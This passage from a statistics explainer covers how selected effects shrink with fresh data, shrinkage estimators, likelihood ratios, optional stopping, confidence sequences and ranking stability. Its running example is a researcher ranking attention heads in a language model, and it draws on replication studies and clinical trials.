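In the running example, correcting the estimate this way gives the researcher back roughly the effect she assumed. If she assumes a true effect of 0.28, the ratio is 2.0, and dividing her estimate of 0.56 by it gives 0.28. If she assumes 0.15, the ratio is 3.6, and the division gives 0.16. The ratio is useful for showing how much a design can exaggerate an effect, but she needs a different method to predict how far her own estimate will fall.

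### Predicting the fall with a shrinkage estimator

A shrinkage estimator pulls a noisy estimate towards zero or a common mean. The simplest version needs a prior, which is a statement of how large effects of this kind tend to be before anyone looks at the data. Van Zwet and Cator use a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The best guess at the true effect is then

shrunken estimate = τ² / (τ² + standard error²) × estimate

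The fraction is close to 1 when true effects vary a lot compared with the standard error, so the estimate barely changes. It is close to 0 when they vary little, because most of any large estimate is then probably noise.

Suppose the researcher's prior is that true effects of heads in models like hers have a standard deviation of 0.10. Her squared standard error is 1/20, or 0.05, so the fraction is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6, and the estimate of 0.56 shrinks to about 0.09, the effect she should expect on fresh prompts. She should then expect the cumulative estimate to fall to 0.33 after 40 prompts and 0.21 after 80. If the head had no effect, she should expect 0.14 after 80 prompts, so under this prior a typical real effect would lose almost as much of its apparent size as noise would.

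The answer depends heavily on the prior, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the highest estimate she should expect among 100 independent heads under each prior.

| Standard deviation of true effects (τ) | Shrunken estimate | Expected cumulative estimate, 80 prompts | Expected highest estimate of 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
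| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.37 |

The last column helps her choose between the priors. If true effects had a standard deviation of 0.22, the best of 100 heads should have scored about 0.79, and there would be a 2% chance of the top score being as low as 0.56. Her results fit the first two rows much better. All 100 estimates would be a better guide than the top score alone. Their variance should be roughly τ² plus the squared standard error (0.05), so she can estimate τ² by subtracting 0.05 from the variance she observes. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the data.

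Shrinkage also corrects for selection. If the prior is right, the true effects of all heads with an estimate of 0.56 average out to the shrunken value, even when the researcher looked at this one because it ranked first. Van Zwet and Cator prove that as the cutoff for selecting results rises, the bias of the shrunken estimate disappears, while the bias of the raw estimate grows. For selected results, shrinkage therefore reduces bias as well as noise.

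This depends on the prior being right. A normal prior suits a model in which many heads have small effects. If most heads do nothing and three or four matter a great deal, a normal prior will shrink the important ones too much. A mixture of several normal distributions works better in that case because it can shrink moderate estimates strongly and leave very large ones almost unchanged.

Van Zwet and colleagues use a mixture of four for the Cochrane trials. By their figures, the true effect in trials with a z-score of 2.5 should average about 69% of the estimate. Applying that percentage would shrink the researcher's 0.56 to 0.38, but she has no reason to think that a head picked from 100 resembles the main result of a clinical trial. Many of those trials tested treatments that people already had good reason to think would work.

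### What happened when larger samples came in

Many small first studies in medical research have been followed by larger ones. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* (Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues, 2016) examined 663 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of all studies on a possible link between one of 12 diseases and something measurable, such as a gene variant, a brain scan or a cognitive test score. For each link, it compared the pooled effect with the effects in the initial study and the largest study.

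The initial study found a significant effect in 359 cases, and the pooled analysis found a significant effect in the same direction in 256 of them. These 256 cases are the most useful here because the effects remained significant as data was added, and most are probably real. Even so, 150 of the initial estimates (59%) were more than 50% higher than the pooled estimate, and 97 (38%) were more than double it.

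A researcher who rejected every effect that shrank substantially would have thrown out most of these findings. The estimates from the largest studies were much closer to the pooled ones, partly because larger studies get more weight in the pooling.

The inflation might be even greater than these figures suggest. Most of the pooled analyses include the initial study, which pulls the pooled figure towards the initial result, and Dumas-Mallet and colleagues acknowledge that selective publication of positive results probably inflates the pooled figures too.

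Initial findings held up much better in some fields than in others. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted a significant finding as replicated if the pooled analysis agreed with it and the initial estimate was no more than twice the pooled one. By that standard, 38 of 45 cognitive and behavioural findings in psychiatry replicated, but only 3 of 46 genetic findings did. The cognitive studies were often small but tested for large effects, whereas the genetic studies were too small for the much weaker effects they tested for. Van Zwet and Cator's theorem predicts this pattern, since power depends on the size of the effect as well as the size of the sample.

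Initial findings with p below 0.005 did no better than significant findings in general, although under the theory a higher z-score should mean less shrinkage. Sampling error may therefore not be the only cause, and flexible analysis or flaws in the early studies could have inflated some of the estimates.

The decline effect is the tendency of reported effects to shrink as studies accumulate. The journalist Jonah Lehrer popularized the idea in 2010, and Gelman and Carlin suspect that selection for significance explains much of this shrinkage in medical research. The Proteus phenomenon is a rapid alternation between extreme, contradictory findings early in a field's history, when a striking first claim makes an equally striking refutation easy to publish. Both terms describe changes in the published literature, which can happen even if the effects themselves stay the same.

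Published studies differ in many ways besides their size, which is a drawback when comparing them. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, avoided this by drawing small samples from one large dataset. They used brain scans of 485 people who had watched short films of moving shapes. In some films the shapes seemed to interact like living things, and in others the shapes moved at random. For each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), they correlated the difference in activity between the two kinds of film with people's agreeableness scores on a personality test.

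In the full sample the correlations were weak, .25 at most, and spread over much of the brain. Cremers and colleagues then drew eight random samples of 30 people. Each sample showed a few isolated spots with strong correlations, almost never in the same place twice. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about .57 to pass their threshold of p < 0.001 in a two-sided test, which is more than double the strongest correlation in the full sample. So every significant result was bound to be strong, and a large overestimate compared with the full data.

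Even the .25 is probably too high, because it is the largest value among many voxels. The winner's curse also applies to the best result in a large sample, though less severely.

The difference in activity between the two kinds of film, ignoring personality, was a much stronger effect. Samples of only 15 people were enough to reliably detect many of the key regions, although the estimates of how strongly those regions responded were still too high. A researcher ablating heads might be in either position. Twenty prompts may be enough to find the important heads if a few of them account for most of the effect, but if many heads each contribute a little, a few will tend to look unusually important in those 20 prompts when they aren't.

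Replication projects come closest to comparing real and false effects, because they repeat the original experiment on new participants according to a fixed plan. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated 21 experiments with samples averaging about five times the original size. From each paper, they chose the most important significant result in the first study that reported a significant treatment effect. Because every effect had passed this significance filter, we would expect even the real ones to shrink.

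According to Calibration Ledger's *social science experiment replication (Nature/Science 2010-2015)*, 13 of the 21 experiments replicated, and the average effect was 50% of the original. That average combines real effects with false ones. Camerer and colleagues estimate that true positives kept 71% of their original size, so a real effect typically lost a little under a third of its size in fresh data. If the false positives fell to zero on average, the 50% and 71% figures imply that about 70% of the original findings were real, close to the 62% that replicated.

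An earlier project repeated 18 economics experiments. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* reports that 11 of the 18 replicated and that the effects averaged 66% of their original size. Each replication had at least 90% power to detect the original effect. But if the true effect is only 66% of the original, a replication planned for 90% power has a 57% chance of reaching significance. Some of the seven failures may therefore be real effects that were smaller than the replications were designed to detect.

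These percentages describe the new data alone. Cumulative estimates fall less because they also include the original data. If someone had pooled each social science experiment with a replication five times its size, an effect that kept 71% of its size in the replication would have kept 76% in the pooled estimate. A false effect with a replication estimate of zero would have kept 17%.

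## How strong is the evidence from a change in the estimate?

Selected effects usually shrink whether or not they are real, so the researcher with 100 heads learns little from seeing her estimate fall. To work out how much she learns, she can compare how likely the fall would be if the effect were real with how likely it would be if the effect were spurious.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by how probable each of them makes an observation:

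likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the effect is real / probability if there is no effect

A ratio above 1 favours the real effect, a ratio below 1 favours chance, and a ratio near 1 is little evidence either way. Calculating the ratio requires a specific size for the real effect. Suppose it is 0.28, half the first estimate.

The researcher runs 20 fresh prompts and adds them to the old ones. Her cumulative estimate falls if the fresh prompts average less than 0.56 (a z-score below 2.5 on those prompts alone). The chance of a fall is 99.4% if the head has no effect and 89% if its true effect is 0.28. The likelihood ratio is 0.89 / 0.994, or 0.9, so a fall alone is almost no evidence that the original result was due to chance.

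A rise in the estimate is much more informative than a fall. It happens 10.6% of the time if the effect is real and 0.6% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of about 17. But rises are rare even when an effect of this size is real, so someone who looks only at the direction of the change will usually see a fall, which is almost no help in telling the two cases apart.

The researcher updates her odds between the two hypotheses by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. If she thought the hypotheses equally likely before the fresh prompts, a fall in the estimate would lower her probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 47%, and a rise would lift it to about 94%.

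### Using the size of the fresh result

She can do better by using how large the fresh effect is. Call the z-score of the 20 fresh prompts f. It centres on 0 if there is no effect and on 1.25 if the true effect is 0.28, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Dividing the height of one curve at f by the height of the other gives

likelihood ratio = exp(1.25f − 0.78)

where 0.78 is half the square of 1.25. If the fresh prompts come out exactly as a real effect of 0.28 predicts (f = 1.25), the ratio is 2.2. If they show no effect at all (f = 0), it is 0.46, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of chance. Starting from even odds, the first result would take her to 69% and the second to 31%.

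The ratio equals 1 when the cumulative estimate is 0.35. For this pair of hypotheses, a fall from 0.56 to any value above 0.35 is evidence for the real effect, although under the rule of thumb it would count as evidence against it.

The next table gives the ratio for three possible sizes of the real effect, each compared with no effect.

| Fresh z-score (f) | Cumulative estimate, 40 prompts | Ratio for a true effect of 0.15 | Ratio for 0.28 | Ratio for 0.56 |
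|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 4.3 | 10 | 23 |

If the estimate halves to 0.28, the data count 23 to 1 against an effect as large as the first estimate, but only weakly against an effect of 0.28 and hardly at all against one of 0.15. A steep fall can therefore refute the original effect size without showing whether the head has any effect.

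Doubling a small set of prompts seldom settles whether the effect is 0.28 or zero. Whichever hypothesis is true, the researcher has only an 11% chance of reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 in its favor. But ratios from independent batches multiply, so three batches of 20 that each gave the typical ratio of 2.2 would together give about 10.

A single larger batch can be decisive, as the 2016 data were for the 750 GeV bump. The combined result of 2.3 sigma favours pure noise by roughly 15 to 1 over a particle half as strong as the bump first suggested. The ratio is approximate because the calculation treats the largest excess in the region as if physicists had chosen its position beforehand.

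### Does the path to the final estimate matter?

People who apply the rule usually watch a curve of the estimate as data is added. When they see it fall from 0.56 to 0.42, they feel that the fall counts against the effect more than an estimate of 0.42 alone would.

Suppose nobody had selected the head, and the first 20 prompts averaged 0.56 and the next 20 averaged 0.28. The researcher's estimate would have fallen from 0.56 to 0.42. If she had run the same prompts in the opposite order, it would have climbed from 0.28 to 0.42. By the rule of thumb, the first curve is suspicious and the second is encouraging, yet both come from the same data, and the order of the prompts was arbitrary.

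Statisticians call the final estimate sufficient. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, write the probability of a full dataset as the probability of the summary, here the mean, times the probability of the individual data points given that mean. Only the first factor depends on the true effect, so the second cancels in a likelihood ratio.

For the researcher's two hypotheses, what remains after n prompts is

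likelihood ratio = exp(n × (0.28 × estimate − 0.039))

With 40 prompts and an estimate of 0.42, this gives about 23 for both curves. Once she knows the final estimate and the number of prompts, she learns nothing more about the size of the effect from how the estimate changed along the way.

This holds exactly for independent, normally distributed items with a known standard deviation. If she also has to estimate the standard deviation, she needs the mean and spread of the data, but still not their order.

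### When the first batch was selected

The researcher selected her head, which weakens the evidence from the first 20 prompts. If she had named the head in advance, a first z-score of 2.5 would be about 10 times as likely with a true effect of 0.28 as with no effect. But if she would have looked at a head only when its score passed 1.96, the selection has to be taken into account. Heads with a true effect of 0.28 pass about 24% of the time, and heads with no effect pass 2.5% of the time. Among heads that pass, a score of 2.5 is about equally common in both groups, and the ratio drops to 1.1.

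She could instead allow for the selection by keeping the ratio of 10 and starting from low odds, because few of the 100 heads are likely to matter. She should not do both, because that would correct for the selection twice.

The winner's curse also carries over into the cumulative estimate. For heads with a true effect of 0.28 that were selected for passing 1.96, the cumulative estimate still averages about 0.42 after 20 fresh prompts and 0.34 after 80. The mean of the fresh prompts alone is noisier, because it uses fewer prompts, but it is unbiased, averaging 0.28 from the start. The simplest way for her to estimate the size of the effect is to report that mean separately.

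### What the path can still reveal

Sufficiency assumes that all the prompts come from one stable source, and the path of the estimate can show that this assumption is wrong. Suppose she runs 80 fresh prompts and gets a mean of 0.20, but the first 40 average 0.50 and the last 40 average −0.10. Two halves of that size would typically differ by about 0.22 by chance. The gap of 0.60 is 2.7 times as large, so she should check whether the later prompts are of a different kind, or whether someone changed the code halfway through.

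A sudden jump in the curve can point to an outlier. In a set of 40 prompts with an estimate of 0.42, a single prompt with an effect of 8 standard deviations would account for almost half of the total. Without it, the estimate would be about 0.23. The mean alone would not reveal this, because 40 prompts that each contributed a little could produce the same value.

Smooth curves need a check too, because people see trends in noise. The researcher can shuffle the order of her fresh prompts a thousand times, draw the curve for each shuffle, and count how many show a drift or jump as large as the one she saw. If many do, the shape of her curve is no reason for concern.

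### Looking repeatedly and stopping when the effect looks right

The calculations so far assume that the researcher chooses the number of prompts in advance and looks at the result once, after running them all. In practice, people often add data, look, and stop when the result seems convincing, which statisticians call optional stopping. The rule of thumb encourages this because it involves watching an effect as data comes in but doesn't specify when to stop.

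In *Protecting against sketchy research practices* (2022), Getty recomputed the result of his own finished reaction-time experiment, which had 66 participants, after each participant from the eighth onwards. The estimated effect fell from 0.024 to 0.007 by the 17th participant, then rose to 0.037 by the 51st, when the p-value first dipped just below 0.05. The p-value dipped below 0.05 again at the 54th participant, but it was 0.16 three participants later and 0.08 with all 66.

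If Getty had checked his results as he collected data, he could have stopped at 51 participants and reported a significant finding. Nobody knows whether the effect in his data is real. If it is, the finding would have been correct, but the estimated effect would have been somewhat too large.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often this misleads people when there is no effect. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each equal batch of data will get at least one significant result 14.2% of the time with 5 tests, 37.4% with 100 and 53.0% with 1,000, according to the summary of their figures in *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) give a rate of nearly 20% for 10 tests in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, citing a note that McPherson later wrote for doctors.

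Five separate experiments would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time. The rate for five looks is lower, at 14.2%, because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. That rate applies if the researcher sets aside her first 20 prompts and tests the fresh ones after every 20, up to 100. If she keeps the first 20 in, the rate is much higher, because she starts with a z-score of 2.5 that may be due to chance.

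This inflation has no limit. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far sums of random items wander, implies that the z-score of pure noise after n prompts keeps returning to a boundary of about √(2 ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Because this boundary rises without limit, a researcher who tests after every prompt and never stops is certain to cross any fixed cutoff eventually.

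She might wait a very long time, because the boundary reaches 1.96 at about 920 items but does not reach 3 until about 10³⁹. But noise often crosses a cutoff long before the boundary reaches it, so the practical risk is crossing it by chance over a few hundred looks.

Pace and Salvan simulated the same problem for confidence intervals, the ranges reported around an estimate. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. They calculated the interval at every sample size from 10 to 4,000, and in 54% of runs it missed the true value at least once. In 27% of runs, two intervals from the same growing dataset did not overlap, so publishing both would have been contradictory.

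### Planned looks

The usual remedy is to plan the looks in advance and make each test stricter. McPherson found that with 10 looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *Sequential Analysis* describes other ways to divide the risk of a false positive among the looks. For three looks, the Pocock correction requires a z-score of 2.289 at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming correction requires 3.471, then 2.454, then 2.004, which makes it very hard to stop early but leaves the last test almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one.

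A later method, alpha spending, lets researchers change the number and timing of the looks as they go, provided the decision to look doesn't depend on the results so far. A researcher who adds 20 prompts because her last result was disappointing breaks that condition.

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) proposes a method closer to the rule of thumb. It is designed for online experiments, which may have no fixed end date, in which companies compare versions of a product. A result must be significant at several looks before anyone declares success, which allows a less strict cutoff at each look. The method turns the idea that a real effect should hold into a test with a known error rate. The rule of thumb has no known error rate because it leaves open how long and how firmly an effect must hold.

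### Trials that stopped early

Stopping at a high point also inflates the estimated size of an effect, even when the effect is real. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because monitoring boards sometimes end a trial early when a treatment seems to be working. The 2005 review *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* found implausibly large effects in such trials, particularly those that recorded few events such as deaths or heart attacks.

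*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77).

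Statistics Done Wrong's *Stopping rules and regression to the mean* describes that figure as an average exaggeration of 29%, but the apparent benefit can grow by much more than that. If the other trials show a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would show about 0.57, a 43% reduction, which is more than double the benefit. If the other trials show no benefit, the stopped trials would still show a 29% reduction.

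The largest gaps came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. After Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, the gaps were no smaller in trials with a formal stopping rule than in those without one. Theory would suggest this, because a stricter cutoff does not remove the winner's curse.

In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in the same journal, several statisticians objected to the comparison. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that trials stop early because their results are good, so grouping trials by whether they stopped early partly groups them by their results and makes a gap between the groups inevitable. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that trials with stopping rules have negligible bias when all of them are averaged together, and that leaving out the ones that stopped early would itself create a bias.

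Two of these critics, the Berrys, disclosed that they were part owners of a company that designs trials of this kind, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Suppose many researchers each study a head with a true effect of 0.28. They test it on 20 fresh prompts, stop if the z-score passes 2.178 (the Pocock cutoff for two looks), and otherwise run 20 more.

About 18% of them stop early, with an average estimate of 0.61. The other 82% finish, with an average of 0.24. Pooling all their prompts gives an average of 0.28, which is the true value.

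The critics are right that the studies that carried on are a poor guide to the true effect, because their average is too low, and that pooling removes the bias. But a reader who has only one of the stopped studies sees an effect more than twice its true size, and she can't use pooling to correct it until the other studies exist.

In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori cited a second comparison from their review. The ratio was 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones. They argued that the true figure probably lies between 0.71 and 0.85. They also argued that real collections of trials differ from ideal ones, because a striking early success may discourage further trials that would correct it, and journals publish positive results more readily.

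Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming took a middle position in the same exchange. They accepted that trials stopped early overestimate benefit, but called the bias modest and noted that researchers use the available statistical corrections less often than they should. They also thought it would be wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment just to get a more precise estimate. An interpretability researcher has no such reason to stop early, since running extra prompts usually takes only some computing time.

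### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

An older dispute underlies these letters. Two researchers could have identical data from 100 prompts, though one planned to use 100 and the other stopped there because the result looked good. Standard significance tests treat the two cases differently. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same title, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates that depend on when a researcher planned to stop are the wrong basis for interpreting data. He thought people should follow the likelihood principle, under which identical data give identical evidence.

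Likelihood ratios have built-in protection against repeated looks at the data. If there is no effect, the chance that the ratio in favour of a given rival hypothesis ever reaches k, at any sample size, is at most 1/k. Pace and Salvan reproduce a short proof by the statistician Herbert Robbins. Each possible run of data in which the ratio reaches k, cut off at the moment it does, is at least k times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under no effect. The total probability of these runs under the rival cannot exceed 1, so their total under no effect cannot exceed 1/k.

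If the researcher compares 0.28 with zero on fresh prompts, she can check the ratio after each prompt and stop whenever she likes, because a head with no effect has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a ratio of 20 or more.

The guarantee requires her to fix the rival effect size before she sees the fresh data. If she compares zero with whatever effect fits best so far, the ratio becomes exp(z²/2), which passes 20 when the z-score is beyond about ±2.45. Even if the data are pure noise, the z-score is certain to pass that threshold eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Anscombe's principle therefore needs some care in practice, because most people watching a curve compare zero with the effect they are currently seeing.

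### Confidence sequences

If the researcher doesn't want to commit to 0.28, she can use Robbins's solution, which is to average the likelihood ratio over a range of rival effects, with weights chosen in advance. The average gives the same protection as a single ratio. She can then test every possible value of the true effect and keep each value whose average ratio has not reached 20. The remaining values form an interval, and the intervals she gets as she adds data form a confidence sequence.

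A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*). An ordinary 95% interval offers this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, an analyst can recalculate the interval continuously and use the data to decide when to stop, without losing control of false positives (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026).

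For n fresh prompts, with the effect in standard deviation units, one such sequence is

fresh mean ± (1/n) × √[(n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ) / (ρα²))]

Here α is the error rate (0.05 for a 95% sequence), and ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest compared with an ordinary one. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and traces it to Robbins. Under Howard and colleagues' tuning rule, ρ should be about an eighth of the sample size that matters most. The table uses ρ = 10, which suits about 80 prompts.

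| Fresh prompts | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | z-score needed to exclude zero at any look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.44 | ±0.73 | 3.26 |
| 80 | ±0.22 | ±0.34 | 3.04 |
| 200 | ±0.14 | ±0.22 | 3.08 |
| 500 | ±0.09 | ±0.14 | 3.18 |
| 2,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.08 | 3.37 |

The required z-score rises slowly as the sample grows, which limits the chance that noise alone will ever cross it. The researcher can check the results whenever she wants, but the intervals are 1.5 to almost 2 times as wide as ordinary ones. For a true effect of 0.28, the interval will typically exclude zero after about 120 fresh prompts, compared with 49 for a single planned test.

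In return, she can test the size of the effect as well as whether it exists. If her fresh mean after 200 prompts is 0.28, the sequence runs from 0.06 to 0.50, so she can reject both no effect and an effect as large as the 0.56 she first saw. If the fresh mean is 0.02, the sequence runs from −0.20 to 0.24, so she can reject 0.28 but not a smaller effect.

Pace and Salvan tested a closely related formula in the simulation where ordinary 95% intervals missed the true value 54% of the time. With a reasonable choice of weights, the confidence sequence missed the true value in 2.3% of runs and produced intervals that contradicted each other in 0.6%.

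The formula assumes a known standard deviation and effects without very heavy tails. If the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation, she can use a version that holds approximately in large samples. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops such intervals, which adapt to the variance of the data. Twenty prompts are probably too few for that approximation to be reliable, so it would be better to collect a larger fresh batch before her first look.

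She also has to leave out the original 20 prompts. A confidence sequence lets her check one head's results as often as she likes, but it doesn't correct for choosing that head from 100 because its first result was high. If she follows the top ten heads on fresh prompts and plans to report whichever does best, a simple correction is to use an error rate of 0.005 for each head instead of 0.05.

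## What does a change in ranking show?

The rule of thumb also applies to the researcher's ranking of all 100 heads. Heads that ranked at the top by luck should fall as she adds prompts. But rankings can change, or stay the same, for reasons unrelated to whether the effects are real. For example, some estimates are noisier than others, and the noisiest tend to end up at the top.

### Why noisy candidates reach the top

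In the late 1990s the Gates Foundation began supporting small schools across the United States. One argument for them was that small schools were unusually common among those with the best test scores. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, describes how he and Harris Zwerling checked this using fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools. Across all the schools, fifth-grade scores had no apparent relation to size, and by 11th grade the larger schools did better.

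A school's average score has a larger standard error when fewer pupils take the test, so small schools' averages vary more and fill both ends of the ranking. Likewise, thinly populated rural counties in America have both the highest and the lowest rates of kidney cancer. A single death is enough to move a county of 100 people from one extreme to the other. Gelman (2005) reports that most of his students get the cancer example wrong every year.

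If the researcher had tested 50 of her heads on 20 prompts and the other 50 on 80 prompts, and none had any effect, the top and bottom heads would each come from the 20-prompt group about 99% of the time. She avoids this by testing every head on the same 20 prompts. She also divides each head's mean fall in the logit difference by its standard deviation, because ranking by the raw fall would favour heads whose effects vary most from prompt to prompt.

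### Reliability

When all the estimates are equally noisy, the accuracy of a ranking depends on how large the noise is compared with the true differences between candidates. Reliability measures this:

reliability = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + standard error²)

It runs from 0, when all the differences between estimates are noise, to 1, when none are. The shrinkage estimator multiplied the researcher's estimate by this same fraction. Wainer discusses this idea as Kelley's equation.

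Reliability is also the expected correlation between estimates from two independent samples of the same size. If the researcher tests all the heads on two separate sets of 20 prompts, the sampling errors in the two sets are independent, so the estimates vary together only through the true effects. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the true effects. The total variance of the estimates in each set is the variance of the true effects plus the squared standard error. Dividing the covariance by this total variance gives the reliability.

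If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, reliability is 0.17 with 20 prompts, 0.44 with 80, 0.67 with 200 and 0.9 with 900. If the standard deviation is 0.22, 200 prompts are enough to reach 0.9.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977) gives a well-known example of a ranking with low reliability. It compares the batting averages (the proportion of attempts that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season with their averages over the rest of the season. Every player had the same number of early at-bats, so none had an advantage from a smaller sample.

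Roberto Clemente led with .400 and stayed first, though his average fell to .346 for the rest of the season. Thurman Munson rose from 17th, with .178, to second, with .316, and Jay Johnstone fell from fourth to 16th. All eight players who started above the group's average of .265 did worse afterwards, and nine of the ten who started below it did better.

The correlation between the early and later averages was about 0.35. Efron and Morris moved each early average about 79% of the way towards .265, which implies a reliability of about 0.21. This reduced the total squared error of their predictions by a factor of about 3.5. The correlation was higher than 0.21 because the later averages cover many more at-bats and so contain less noise.

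### A ranking of pure noise

To judge whether a ranking has held up, the researcher needs to know how stable it would look if it reflected only noise. Suppose none of the 100 heads has an effect, and she runs 20 more prompts and ranks the heads again using all 40.

When the sample doubles, each cumulative estimate is half the old mean plus half the fresh mean. If the estimates are pure noise, the variance of the cumulative estimates is half that of the old ones, and so is the covariance between the two. Their correlation is therefore 0.5 / √0.5, or about 0.71. In general, when a sample grows from n to N and keeps the old data, the correlation in pure noise is √(n/N).

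The rank correlation, computed from the heads' positions instead of their estimates, is about 0.69 for normally distributed estimates. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, derive a formula for how often noise leaves two candidates in the same order:

chance of the same order = 1/2 + arctan(standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of noise) / π

They use it to compare a noisy ranking with the true one, but it also applies here. The total over 40 prompts is the old total plus an independent new total with the same variance, so the ratio is 1 and the chance is 75%.

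On the fresh prompts alone, both correlations are expected to be 0, and any two heads keep their order 50% of the time. The cumulative ranking looks fairly stable only because half of its data was also used in the original ranking. After 40 prompts, about 4.7 of the original top ten would still be in the cumulative top ten, compared with one on the fresh prompts alone. A head that originally came first with a score of 2.5 would typically still be around fifth in the cumulative ranking.

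Smaller additions make pure noise look even more stable. If the researcher goes from 200 prompts to 220, the two sets of estimates will correlate at about 0.95 even if no head has any effect.

The next table shows what she should expect when some of the effects are real. It covers 20 old prompts and 20 fresh ones.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Correlation with fresh estimates | Pairs in the same order, fresh | Correlation with cumulative estimates | Pairs in the same order, cumulative |
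|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 55% | 0.76 | 78% |
| 0.22 | 0.49 | 66% | 0.86 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.96 | 91% |

The fresh estimates separate the cases much better. With 100 heads, a correlation near zero typically varies by about 0.1 by chance, so a fresh correlation of 0.49 would be clear evidence that at least some heads differ. A fresh correlation of 0.17 would be inconclusive.

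These benchmarks still hold when a prompt raises or lowers the results of all heads together, because such a shift does not change their order. If heads fall into groups whose members behave alike, the expected values stay the same, but the results from any one sample vary more around them.

### Real effects that keep changing places

A ranking can also change when every effect in it is real. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations. With 200 prompts, their expected z-scores are about 6.4 and 5.7, so there is little doubt that both matter, but it is much less certain which will rank first.

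How reliably two heads can be ranked depends on the standard error of the difference between their effects. In standard deviation units, this is √(2(1 − r)/n), where r is the correlation between the two heads' effects across prompts and n is the number of prompts. The correlation reduces this error, because a prompt that exaggerates one head's effect tends to exaggerate the other's too. The table gives the chance that the weaker head ranks above the stronger one.

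| Prompts | Wrong order, r = 0.5 | Wrong order, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 44% |
| 200 | 24% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 6% |

With 20 prompts, the order of the two heads is close to random. If the gap between their effects were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the order would still be close to random at 2,000 prompts, because resolving a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. If their effects were exactly equal, the heads would keep changing places no matter how many prompts she added.

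Near-ties are more common in the middle of a ranking than at the top. If 100 true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22, the top two are about 0.08 apart on average, while neighbours in the middle are about 0.0055 apart. With r = 0.5, she would need about 430 prompts to reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5% for the top pair, and about 90,000 for a pair in the middle. If heads ranked 40th to 60th keep swapping places, she learns almost nothing about whether their effects are real.

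### Why lists of cancer genes disagreed

In the early 2000s, several research groups looked for genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicts how the patient will fare, but their lists barely overlapped. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues point out in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* that a list of 456 genes from one study and a list of 231 from another had only 17 genes in common.

To rule out differences in patients, equipment and methods, they reanalyzed a single dataset of 96 patients. They drew ten random subsets of 77 patients, ranked 5,852 genes in each by their correlation with survival, and kept the top 70 to match the length of one of the published lists. On average, two of these lists shared 33.7 of their 70 genes.

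This moderate agreement is partly due to shared patients, since any two subsets had at least 58 in common. By the same reasoning as for the 100 heads, lists of pure noise would have shared about 23 genes. When Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues drew the patients with replacement to reduce this dependence, the number of shared genes fell to 12.2, compared with about six for pure noise.

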